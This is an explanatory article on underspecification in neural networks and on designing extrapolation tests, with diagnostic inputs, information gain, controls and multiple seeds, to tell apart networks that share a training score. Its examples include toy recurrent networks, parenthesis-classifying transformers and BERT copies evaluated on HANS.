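# Using extrapolation to tell apart neural networks that fit the same training task

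## Why networks with the same training score can compute different things

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. These are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure starts from random values, runs the network on example inputs, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones (the loss), and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The usual procedure, gradient descent, repeats this adjustment many thousands of times. This gives the developer a program that does the task, but no description of how it does it.

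A training task can usually be solved in more than one way, so two networks can give the same correct answers on the training data but compute them differently. The difference may show only on kinds of input that were not in the training data. In an extrapolation test, researchers give trained networks such inputs to find out what the networks compute.

The training distribution is the range and mix of inputs used in training. Suppose a network is trained to compare two pulses separated by a delay of 5 to 20 time steps. An example with a delay of 12 is in-distribution even if its pair of pulse strengths did not appear in training. A delay of 40 is out-of-distribution (OOD). Developers normally score a network on in-distribution examples held back from training. This detects networks that have merely memorised their examples, but it doesn't measure how a network handles a delay of 40.

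Inputs can fall outside the training distribution in different ways. The delay of 40 takes a familiar quantity beyond its training range. For an image classifier trained only on red squares and blue circles, a blue square is a new combination of familiar features. For a cleaning robot trained in empty offices, an office with people at their desks is a new situation, and it may be unclear which behaviour counts as correct.

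Underspecification occurs when several different solutions fit the training data equally well and get the same score. A solution is the algorithm or dynamics by which a trained network performs its task. Which solution a network learns depends partly on chance, because each training run has a random seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. It also depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture or training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

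### An example small enough to solve by hand

A recurrent neural network (RNN) carries a state from one time step to the next, and each new state depends on the previous state and the current input. About the smallest one worth studying has a state of two numbers and no input after the start. At every step it multiplies the state by a fixed two-by-two table of weights, W:

x(t+1) = W x(t)

*Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) uses a toy task because its solutions can be worked out exactly. The state starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) after two steps.

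The state can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. In two steps, it has to move from one unit right of the centre to one unit above it, which is a quarter turn anticlockwise. A W that turns the point by 45 degrees at each step achieves this. So does −W, the same table with every sign reversed. At each step it turns the point by 45 degrees and then moves it to the opposite side of the centre, and over two steps these moves to the opposite side cancel. A third network, V, with rows (−2, −4) and (1, 3), also takes the point to the right place in two steps, but V is not a rotation.

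| Step | W | −W | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (−2, 1) |
| 2 (scored) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | (−4, 3) |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−4, 5) |

All three have a loss of exactly zero, so scoring them at step 2 cannot tell them apart, but running them for one more step can. At step 3, W and −W are at opposite points of the circle, and neither is wrong because the task sets no answer for that step. At step 4 they agree again, so doubling the length of the trial, a natural first choice for an extrapolation test, would not reveal this difference.

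W and −W agree at every even step, from every starting point, because the minus signs cancel in pairs. A researcher could run both networks for 4, 10 and 1,000 steps from a hundred new starting points and wrongly conclude that they are the same. The same test at step 4 distinguishes V from both, and V's state keeps growing while the other two keep circling. So whether an extrapolation test works well depends on which solutions it has to separate.

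Let A be the effect of applying the weights twice. The task fixes the first column of A and leaves the second free, which gives a continuous family of possible As. Each A then needs a square root, a table of weights that yields A when applied twice. Some As have none, a rotation like the one above has two (W and −W), and the A that belongs to V has four. Solutions can therefore differ smoothly, through a gradual change in A, or in jumps, from one root of the same A to another. When Turner and colleagues ran gradient descent from random initial weights, it ended at different places in this space of solutions, consistent with the algebra. Running a network for two steps from a new starting point reveals a change in A, but a switch between roots of the same A shows up only at odd steps.

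### Two neurons that arrive on time in different ways

Useful networks are nonlinear, and for those nobody can list the solutions by algebra. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a nonlinear version with two neurons in continuous time:

dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x)

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that levels off for large values, which limits each neuron's influence. The state again starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1), but now at time 10. The loss is half the squared distance from the target at that time, so the state's path before and after doesn't affect it. With only four weights to train, the researchers could try 10,000 random initializations.

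Three networks with the same training score can reach the target in qualitatively different ways. In one, the state settles near the target at a fixed point, where the dynamics stop. In another, it joins a limit cycle, a closed loop that passes near the target and repeats indefinitely. In the third, which has a transient solution, the activity grows, passes through the target at about the right moment and then decays to zero.

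At time 10, the three networks perform equally well. After that, the first stays at the target, the second leaves and returns on every cycle, and the third decays. A single late measurement would separate the first from the third, but it might not distinguish the first network's fixed point from the second's limit cycle if it were taken as the second passed the target. This is the same problem as at step 4, and measuring at several times avoids it.

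Turner and colleagues also mapped where these solutions lie. A flat slice through the four-dimensional space of weights, chosen to contain the three example networks, accounts for 94% of the variance among all the solutions found. On that slice, some solutions form one continuous band and others lie on separate islands. A bifurcation, a boundary at which the kind of motion changes, cuts across the band, so two networks with nearly equal weights and equal loss can still produce different kinds of motion after the trial ends. A network's initial weights, and hence its seed, largely determine which region it ends up in.

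The architecture matters as well. When the researchers replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, no network converged to a limit cycle, and some had states that grew without bound. Networks whose activity dies away were present but uncommon with tanh, so someone who trained only a handful might never have met one. (The same paper finds comparable variety in larger networks on three tasks from neuroscience.)

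### How training breaks the tie

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, give an example of inductive bias. Their linear RNN receives one pulse and must reproduce its size after a fixed delay, with no constraint on the output at any other time. The network can hold the value in a single slowly fading pattern of activity, or pass the signal down a long chain of patterns that amplifies it just before the answer is due. The chain needs large weights but keeps total activity low, while the slow pattern uses smaller weights but more total activity. Although the task favors neither solution, gradient descent from small initial weights finds something close to the slow pattern, because this training method tends towards small weights and simple structure.

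Getting ten similar networks from ten seeds doesn't show that the task has only one solution, because the ten may share a bias. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) tested how far the solutions extend beyond those that ordinary training finds. They started with a 64-neuron RNN that stores three binary memories, with a separate fixed point for each of the eight possible states. They then changed its weights in small steps that barely altered its output, correcting any drift along the way. In some runs, they also steered the changes to make the network's internal activity as different from the original as possible.

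The steered walks ended much further from the original network in internal activity than ten networks trained from new seeds, although every network in the comparison kept an accuracy above 99.9%. Some of the differences affected behavior under the right conditions. One steered network's memories drifted when it had to hold them for unusually long, and another recovered less well after the researchers disturbed its state. Unusual solutions are not always more fragile, though. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that penalizing resemblance to earlier networks produced alternatives that sometimes did better than expected in difficult out-of-distribution conditions.

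### When two networks count as different

Turner and colleagues discuss whether −W is a different solution from W or the same one with a sign changed. They match Aristotle's four kinds of explanation (what a thing consists of, its form, how it came about and what it is for) to a network's architecture, its algorithm or dynamics, its training and its task. They then settle for a criterion that an experimenter could in principle also apply to an animal. Two solutions are different if they differ qualitatively in either their activity on trained inputs or their behaviour on untrained ones. By that standard W and −W are different solutions, because they differ on both counts, at step 1 and at step 3.

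Two networks don't need matching weights to compute the same thing, because renumbering a network's neurons changes its table of weights without changing anything it does.

The "or" in the criterion leaves open how activity and behaviour relate. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured both in 3,400 RNNs across four tasks, after training the networks on each task to a common loss threshold. For the OOD test, they doubled the delay or the whole length of the trial. When they adjusted training to reshape the networks' internal features more strongly, activity on the trained task became more similar across networks, but errors on the longer trials became more varied. They suspect that the networks had fitted the training distribution too closely. Their measure of behaviour is fairly crude because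 it captures only how widely the size of the error varies, and two networks can be wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that networks with similar activity in training will behave similarly elsewhere.

The word "qualitatively" in the definition is also vague. Turner and colleagues examined a task in which a network must add up one of two input streams, depending on a cue. All their networks developed roughly the same internal structure for it, and their responses to unfamiliar inputs differed a good deal quantitatively but not qualitatively. The definition doesn't specify how large a quantitative difference must be to count as qualitative, so it doesn't settle whether these networks found one solution or many. Untrained inputs are also unlimited, so agreement on every test so far doesn't prove that two networks are the same. Turner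 and colleagues leave open whether similar dynamics in training are enough to count as the same solution, and when it is safe to assume that a task has a universal solution. They ask that every study state its own criterion. It seems most useful to treat activity and extrapolation as two kinds of evidence about the underlying algorithm, since either can miss a difference that the other picks up.

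### Where the concern comes from

The standard machine learning reference is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). It defines a training pipeline as underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally strong scores on held-out data from the training distribution. Its simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference, so they fit β = 0.3 and D = 10 as well as β = 0.7 and D = 2, which both give growth of 0.2 a day. Over the full epidemic, the same equations predict that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

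They then showed the same thing in working systems. Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, differing only in random seed, averaged 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated pictures.

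The widening spread is a sign of underspecification, which makes retrained copies of a network disagree with one another. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a structural failure, such as that of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. When a misleading clue like that improves the training score, every high-scoring network should learn to use it, and retraining with a new seed should reproduce the fault.

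Psychologists met this problem in human learners long before. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, credit a 1963 report by J. D. Carroll with setting out the logic. People who learn by trial and error which response goes with which stimulus may have learned the rule, or they may remember the examples and give the response that went with the most similar one. The two are hard to tell apart within the trained range. DeLosh and colleagues trained 36 students on an arch-shaped curve, using stimuli between 30 and 70 on a scale of 100, and then tested them on the rest of the scale. For a stimulus of 1, the rule gives a response of about 10, while answering from the most similar example gives about 177, the response learned at the edge of the trained range.

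Of the 36 students, 29 extended the curve at both ends, 5 extended it only at the low end, and 2 did not extend it and kept giving responses from training. Their accuracy within the trained range did not reveal these differences. The students who extrapolated mostly failed to follow the true curve, and their responses fell away less steeply than the rule required. Neither pure account fitted the averages. The best fit came from a hybrid model that stores examples and, when a new stimulus arrives, extrapolates in a straight line from the nearest ones.

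## Choosing test inputs on which the candidate rules disagree

DeLosh and colleagues could interpret their students' responses outside the trained range because they knew what each account of learning predicted there. A low score on an input chosen only because it is unfamiliar doesn't identify the network's algorithm, since many different algorithms would also do badly on it. The designer of an extrapolation test therefore starts with the possible algorithms and looks for inputs on which they give different outputs.

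### From a list of rules to a set of inputs

A candidate rule is an explicitly stated algorithm that would produce the correct answers on the training distribution. The researcher lists the candidates, checks that each one fits the training data, and finds diagnostic inputs, meaning inputs on which at least two candidates give different answers. Then, before the test, the researcher writes down every rule's prediction for every chosen input.

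Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used a task simple enough to do all this by hand. They trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to accept or reject strings of opening and closing parentheses. Three rules matter here:

- EQUAL-COUNT accepts a string that contains as many "(" as ")".
- NESTED accepts a string if the counts are equal and, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. It accepts "(())" and rejects "())(", which goes wrong at the third symbol.
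- FIRST-SYMBOL accepts any string that starts with "(".

Half of the training strings satisfied both EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED, and the other half satisfied neither, so either rule classifies every training example correctly. FIRST-SYMBOL would score about 75% on the training set. It accepts every string it should, because a properly nested string must start with "(", but it also accepts about half of the strings it should reject, such as "((((".

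FIRST-SYMBOL thus fails the training check and is not strictly a candidate rule. It still belongs on the list, because a network may follow a rule on OOD strings even if that rule cannot explain its training score. Some of the networks followed FIRST-SYMBOL on OOD strings while classifying familiar strings almost perfectly. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that these networks suppress it only on familiar inputs.

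There are 16 strings of length 4, and six of them have equal counts:

| String | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED | FIRST-SYMBOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(())" | accept | accept | accept |
| "()()" | accept | accept | accept |
| "())(" | accept | reject | accept |
| ")(()" | accept | reject | reject |
| ")()(" | accept | reject | reject |
| "))((" | accept | reject | reject |

EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED disagree on the last four inputs. Of these, NESTED and FIRST-SYMBOL disagree only on "())(", because the other three start with ")".

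A network could answer the four diagnostic strings in 16 different patterns, and the three rules predict only three of them. If the researcher wrote down the predictions beforehand, any of the other 13 patterns counts against all three rules. Without that record, it is tempting to make up a rule that fits whatever pattern turned up.

### Scoring answers by the rule they match

The training data are consistent with either accepting or rejecting "())(", so neither answer is a mistake. Li and colleagues report accuracy on their OOD strings with NESTED as the answer key, but this is only a convention. A network with 0% accuracy follows EQUAL-COUNT perfectly on those strings.

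Scores in between are harder to interpret. A network that follows FIRST-SYMBOL gets about 55% on the OOD strings, because about 55% of them start with ")". Among strings with m opening and m closing parentheses that are not properly nested, a fraction (m + 1)/(2m) start with ")". This is 75% for strings of 4 symbols and 55% for strings of 20 symbols, which is close to the average length in the experiment. A network that guessed at random would score 50%, which is hard to tell from 55%. Some of the deeper networks also passed through this range during training without following FIRST-SYMBOL.

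Splitting the same answers by first symbol removes the ambiguity. FIRST-SYMBOL scores 100% on strings that start with ")" and 0% on the rest when graded by the NESTED rule, while random guessing scores about 50% on both groups. Reporting which rule each answer matches, for each group of inputs, is better than giving one overall accuracy, but it requires a category for answers that match no rule.

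### Measuring how well an input separates the rules

For two rules f and g, the disagreement set contains every input on which their answers differ:

D(f, g) = {x : f(x) ≠ g(x)}

If two rules both fit the training distribution perfectly, every input on which they disagree lies outside it, so more examples from that distribution cannot separate them. A test meant to identify one rule among several needs, for every pair of rules, at least one input on which the two disagree.

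Expected information gain measures how much an input helps when there are several candidates. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits: H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the p are the probabilities of the possible rules. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) defines the expected gain as the average reduction in entropy that the outcome of an experiment will bring. For an input x with possible answers y,

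EIG(x) = H(before) − Σ p(y | x) H(after seeing y)

Three equally likely rules have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Suppose the researcher tests ")()(". With probability 1/3 the network accepts it, which leaves only EQUAL-COUNT and no uncertainty. With probability 2/3 the network rejects it, which leaves NESTED and FIRST-SYMBOL and one bit of uncertainty. On average 0.67 bits of uncertainty remain, so the test provides 0.92 bits of information. A second string that starts with ")" adds nothing, because NESTED and FIRST-SYMBOL both reject it. Testing "())(" second instead separates those two rules, which brings the total to 1.58 bits and identifies the rule.

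These figures assume that a network always follows its rule. If it gave the opposite answer 10% of the time, ")()(" would yield only 0.48 bits, and testing more strings of that kind would help.

The calculation also assumes that the true rule is on the list. A network might have learned a fourth rule, LAST-SYMBOL, which accepts any string that ends with ")". This rule rejects both ")()(" and "())(", as NESTED does, so the two-string test would misidentify it as NESTED. The string ")(()" would reveal the error, because LAST-SYMBOL accepts it and NESTED rejects it, but in the calculation with three rules that string adds zero bits. A sensible design includes some inputs that look redundant, because they can show that the list is incomplete.

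### When the outputs are graded

Many networks give graded outputs, such as an estimate of a duration, and the candidate rules usually have adjustable parameters. Two such rules may differ slightly at almost every input, so the useful measure is how far apart they remain after the rival has had its best fit. Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a criterion for this in 1975, called T-optimality. As Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, explain, it treats one rule, η₁, as true and lets the rival, η₂, adjust its parameters θ. The researcher then chooses ξ, the share of trials to spend on each input x, to maximise

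min over θ of Σ ξ(x) [η₁(x) − η₂(x, θ)]²

The minimum gives the rival its best chance. The maximisation then picks the inputs on which even the best-fitting rival errs most.

Suppose the true curve is x³, the rival is any straight line, and inputs run from −1 to 1. No single input can distinguish the two, because a line can pass through any one point on the curve. With equal numbers of trials at −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, the best line has a mean squared error of 0.040. The T-optimal design uses −1, −1/2, 1/2 and 1, with twice as many trials at the inner points, and raises the error to 0.0625. Dette and colleagues simulated both designs with 48 noisy observations. When the cubic term had a coefficient of 2, they detected it 90% of the time with the T-optimal design and 64% with the evenly spaced one. For more than two rivals, *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) describes a version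 that weights each comparison by its importance.

In an extrapolation test the rival has less freedom, because it must also fit the training data. A simpler method then works well, which is to fit both curves to the data so far and take the next measurement where they are furthest apart. In *Robust discrimination designs*, Wiens (2009) traces this method to Hunter and Reiner in 1965.

One example in that paper shows how extrapolation can help. The curves 1 − e^(−x) and 1.22x/(0.91 + x) both rise and level off, and the second has the parameters that best match it to the first for inputs from 0.1 to 5. Within that range, the largest gap between them is about 0.043, at an input of 0.3, and a measurement where the curves cross would not help tell them apart. Beyond the range, the gap grows to 0.12 at an input of 10 and 0.17 at 20. With the same noise, one measurement at 20 distinguishes the curves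 about as well as fifteen at 0.3, the best input within the range.

Wiens warns that methods like these assume one of the two formulas is exactly right. His robust designs allow for small errors in both formulas by spreading the trials over neighbouring inputs instead of repeating the best one. Spreading the trials can have little effect on the chance of detecting the difference. With 20 trials and little noise, requiring at least six different inputs lowered that chance only from 73% to 71%.

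### Widening a range

The simplest way to test a network outside its training distribution is to extend one quantity, such as a delay or the length of a string, beyond the values used in training. This shows how the network's output depends on that quantity and can distinguish a learned rule from memorized examples, as it did with the students.

A network's response far outside the training range may reflect a limit unrelated to its rule. A network of tanh neurons, for instance, may give a flat response there because its neurons have saturated, but a network that answers from the nearest remembered example also gives a flat response. Where the flattening starts helps to tell the two apart, because it should start at the edge of the training range if the network uses the nearest example, while saturation can start anywhere.

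Longer strings cause a similar problem for transformers that learn a separate code for each position, because training never adjusted the codes for positions beyond the longest training string. Li and colleagues avoided this by choosing lengths the same way for the OOD strings as for the training strings. The two sets differ instead in the order of the symbols.

### Setting cues in conflict

When two features both predict the answer in training, good training performance doesn't show which one the network uses. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, describe a classifier that separates pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so a network could score well by detecting traces of the camera. In a phone picture of a wolf, the animal predicts "wild" and the camera predicts "pet",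 so the network's answer suggests which feature it uses.

The result shows which cue determined the network's answer for that picture, which may not be the cue the network generally relies on. For example, the wolf may be small and blurred while the camera traces are strong, and a network that uses both cues would answer differently if their strengths changed. Varying the strength of each cue separately addresses this problem. Editing a picture to create the conflict may also introduce a third cue, a problem addressed by making the same edits to pictures without a conflict.

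The test inputs should also include conflicts in both directions. A network that uses the camera should call the wolf a pet and a professional portrait of a cat a wild animal. One that uses the animal should give the opposite answers. A network that calls both of them pets matches neither rule, and may default to that answer when a picture is unusual. If it had been tested only on the wolf, it would have seemed to use the camera.

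### Recombining familiar parts

A new arrangement of familiar parts can show whether a network relies on structure or on surface order. Li and colleagues had a second set of transformers turn statements into yes/no questions. From "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the network should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Moving the first auxiliary verb gives this answer, and so does moving the main clause's auxiliary.

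The rules produce different questions when the extra clause describes the subject, as in "My unicorn that doesn't sleep does move the dogs". Moving the first auxiliary to the front gives a question that starts with "Doesn't", while moving the main auxiliary gives one that starts with "Does". Because the output is a whole sentence, it can also match neither rule, for example by starting with a word that isn't in the statement.

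The new arrangement may be difficult for its own reasons, which would confound the test. The subject is now longer, and the main verb comes later than usual. A network that has learned the structural rule might still fail to parse the sentence. If it then defaults to the first auxiliary, its answer matches the surface rule, even though it would have followed the structural rule on easier sentences.

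### Synthesising inputs that maximise disagreement

When the candidates are too complicated to compare by hand, a computer can search for inputs that divide them. Golan and colleagues did this to find out which of several neural networks classify images most like people. The networks were the candidates, and people were the system under test. A controversial stimulus is an input to which at least two candidates give clearly different responses. For network A, network B and two classes a and b, their basic score for an image x is

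c(x) = min{p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x)}

The score is high only if A is confident that the image shows a and B is confident that it shows b. If A gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and B gives "3" a probability of 0.4, the score is 0.4. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the score. The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75. They would have preferred to use expected information gain, but it was hard to compute for networks this complex without strong assumptions.

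The search doesn't require knowing the correct answer, because when two networks disagree about an image, at least one of them must also disagree with a human viewer. Both can be wrong. When the researchers searched for images on which ordinary digit classifiers disagreed, they often got ones that one network confidently classified as a 3 and another as a 7, while people saw no digit. Kriegeskorte, interviewed in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, treats such a result as a weakness in both models and a reason to build a new one.

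Thirty people judged 720 synthetic images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. Over the whole set, the best predictor of their judgements was a generative network, which models what each digit looks like instead of learning only to tell digits apart. But on the ordinary digits alone, conventional classifiers predicted their judgements better. A ranking of networks on synthetic inputs may therefore not hold on natural ones.

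Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, used Bayesian experimental design to extend the approach to judgements of how different two faces look. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, then measured what optimising the face pairs adds. They tested how well six networks with the same basic architecture but different training predicted the judgements of 864 people. On randomly sampled frontal faces, no two networks differed significantly in how well they predicted these judgements. On face pairs optimised for disagreement, two of the networks did clearly worse than the other four.

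Random pairs of faces separated some of the networks without optimisation when the angle of the head varied, which changes the pixels but not the person. With photorealistic faces, random pairs were enough to put one network ahead of the other five. It may be worth trying varied inputs before building a search, especially inputs in which features that usually occur together vary independently.

An optimiser can also find peculiarities of one network that have little to do with its general method. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four image classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to a picture. They restricted the search to images that a generator trained on natural pictures could produce, so that the images would contain object-like forms. Sixty people then chose between the two classes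 that the targeted networks had given each image.

Each network agreed with people on 49% to 51% of the images made to target it, and on 65% to 72% of the images made to divide two of the other networks. People's choices matched the majority of other viewers about 86% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. Each choice agrees with exactly one of the two targeted networks, so the average over all four networks has to be about 50%. The experiment found that none of the four did clearly better than the others. In simulations where one network's predictions generated the choices, that network agreed with 86% to 88% of the simulated choices.

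The difference between targeted and untargeted images suggests that much of the disagreement was specific to the targeted networks. Reznik and colleagues had only one trained copy of each network, so they could not tell whether this disagreement came from the architecture or from that particular copy. Anyone who synthesises inputs on which two trained networks disagree has the same problem, and can reduce it by testing the inputs on copies trained from other seeds.

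Synthesised sets can also be unbalanced. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports that some pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, produced usable images more often than others. Fixing the number of images per pair in advance prevents these pairs from dominating the result.

### When nobody can list the rules

A researcher who has no explicit rules to compare can have a computer propose them. *ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this to recover how a simulated agent learns which of several options brings rewards. The system fits a set of small networks to the agent's choices so far, with a penalty that favours simple internal structure. It then searches for the reward schedule on which the fitted networks disagree most, runs the agent on that schedule, adds the result to the data and fits new networks. This is a form of query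 by committee, an established method that uses disagreement among models that fit the existing data to choose the next question.

For two agents with different learning rules, the method needed between a fifth and a tenth as many experiments as random schedules. It often chose schedules that a person would be unlikely to design. To tell apart two agents that differed only in learning speed, the search alternated long blocks in which different options were rewarded, then left out one reward in the middle of a block. All ten runs of the search included this omission.

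The method has the same weakness as the two-string test. If every fitted network is wrong in the same way, the search keeps choosing inputs irrelevant to the real algorithm. Éltető and colleagues cite cases in which random experiments did better for this reason. Including some randomly chosen OOD inputs in the test is an easy precaution.

### How far outside the range to go

Testing further outside the training range often widens the gap between two rules' predictions, but it also makes the network more likely to stop following either rule. For the two levelling-off curves above, moving from the edge of the training range at 5 to an input of 10 triples the gap, from 0.04 to 0.12. Moving from 20 to 50 adds only 0.03, which is too little to justify the risk. A reasonable choice is the nearest input at which the predicted gap is clearly larger than the variation in the network's answers.

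Testing at gradually increasing distances from the training range is safer than testing a single distant input. If training used delays of 5 to 20 steps, a researcher might test 22, 25, 31, 40 and 63. A network whose answers follow one rule at all of these delays gives better evidence for that rule than one that happens to match it at 63. A sudden change at 31 suggests that something else is determining the answers from there on, so they are weak evidence about what the network does within its training range. Irregular steps can also reveal differences that regular spacing misses, like the one between the rotating networks W and −W.

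### Control inputs

A control input is as unfamiliar to the network as the diagnostic inputs, but all the candidate rules give the same answer to it. If the network gets the controls wrong, unfamiliarity alone is disrupting it, so its answers to the diagnostic inputs are weak evidence for any rule.

In the parentheses task, for example, NESTED rejects every OOD string, so a network that rejected anything unfamiliar would also score 100%. Such a network is plausible, since Li and colleagues found that their networks tended to reject the OOD strings early in training, probably because the training strings they had to reject were far more varied than those they had to accept.

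A network may reject "())(" because the string is unfamiliar, not because it violates NESTED. Testing for this requires an unfamiliar string that both rules accept, but there are none within the trained lengths. Every string satisfies both EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED, neither of them, or EQUAL-COUNT alone. Training covers the first two groups, and the rules disagree only on the third. The researcher therefore has to create controls by leaving some strings that satisfy both rules out of training, for instance all those nested more than six deep. A network that accepts these controls and rejects "())(" is not simply rejecting every unfamiliar string.

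Controls are easier to find in other tasks. If a network compares two pulses, we can test it with a delay of 40 and one pulse far stronger than the other. This input is unfamiliar, but every plausible rule gives the same answer. In the question task, "My unicorn that does sleep does move the dogs" has the same new structure as the diagnostic sentence, but both rules give a question that starts with "Does". A network that starts the question with any other word is failing to handle the structure itself.

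### Rehearsing the test on known rules

Researchers can test the whole design in simulation before they involve any trained network. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024) include this step in *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, a tutorial on experiments that compare models of human behaviour, and revise the design or the models if the simulated results are poor. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) gives the relevant measure, model recovery accuracy, which is the probability that the procedure identifies the true model among the alternatives.

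A researcher can rehearse an extrapolation test by writing each candidate rule as a short program, adding random errors at a realistic rate, and scoring the program's answers as planned. With error-free programs for the three parentheses rules, a test that uses only strings starting with ")" always identifies EQUAL-COUNT but cannot distinguish NESTED from FIRST-SYMBOL. Guessing between those two gives an overall recovery accuracy of 67%, and adding the string "())(" raises it to 100%. The rehearsal should also include a rule that is not on the candidate list, such as LAST-SYMBOL, to check that the scoring can return "none of these".

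## Training enough networks and matching them before the test

Testing one network is enough if the question is about that network, for instance because a company plans to deploy it. But most researchers who run extrapolation tests want to know what an architecture tends to learn from a task. Each trained network is then one observation, like one patient in a drug trial, from the population of networks that the training procedure can produce. The researcher wants to know which solutions occur in that population and how often.

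### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured how much copies of one network can differ. They added an untrained classifier to BERT, a language model already trained on general text. They then trained the whole network on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They did this 100 times, changing only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

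Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples from MNLI, the dataset used for training. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. The 9,815 examples included 6,526 that all 100 copies got right and 526 that all 100 got wrong.

The OOD test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect three heuristics that a network is likely to pick up from MNLI:

- Lexical overlap accepts any second sentence whose words all occur in the first. From "The doctor was paid by the actor", it wrongly concludes that the doctor paid the actor.
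- Subsequence accepts any second sentence that appears in the first as an unbroken run of words. From "The doctor near the actor danced", it concludes that the actor danced.
- Constituent accepts any second sentence that is a complete grammatical unit of the first. From "If the artist slept, the actor ran", it concludes that the artist slept.

For each heuristic, HANS contains pairs on which the heuristic gives the wrong answer and control pairs on which it gives the right one. All 100 copies scored at least 93% on the control pairs for every heuristic.

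The copies differed most on pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. The simplest of these swap subject and object: "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66% (guessing would score 50%). The mean was 19% and the standard deviation 17 points, so the copies were spread along the range rather than split between its two ends. A researcher with only one copy might have concluded that BERT ignores word order or that it usually takes it into account, and either copy would have scored about 84% on MNLI.

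Other failures hardly varied. On passive sentences like the one about the doctor and the actor, no copy scored above 4%, which suggests that this fault comes from the training recipe and not the seed. No copy scored above 14% on the pairs where the subsequence heuristic fails. A copy that does well on swapped pairs may therefore be following this narrower heuristic, which rejects them because their words are in a different order, instead of using grammar.

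### Variation in other tasks

The 100 copies all started from the same BERT weights, and McCoy and colleagues suspect that repeating BERT's own training would have made them vary even more. Networks trained from scratch can differ more sharply. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each network size. They then tested the networks on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed.

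COGS, a benchmark that Kim and Linzen introduced in 2020, tests whether a network can translate English sentences into logical formulas when familiar parts appear in new places. In one test, "hedgehog" is always the subject in training sentences and the object in test sentences. In a harder one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training and then appear as subjects. The largest transformer in *COGS* scored 95% in-distribution but averaged 20% (±26 points) over five runs on the new kinds of sentences. Since accuracy can't fall below zero, at least one run must have scored more than double the average.

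*Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) reports that almost all the models tested on COGS scored above 99% in-distribution, but their scores on the new sentences ranged from 10% to 70%. The experiment first appeared in *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* (Conklin, Wang and colleagues, 2021). The 10% to 70% range covers several kinds of model, so the seed explains only part of it. With the architecture and training method fixed, models trained from ten different seeds scored between 54% and 73%. Some seeds also did consistently better than others across conditions, so a new method tested on one of the better seeds could wrongly look like an improvement.

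The training data matter too. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found that adding more kinds of noun phrase to the COGS training set helped transformers on the harder test. A low score on that test may therefore be due more to the dataset than to a limitation of transformers.

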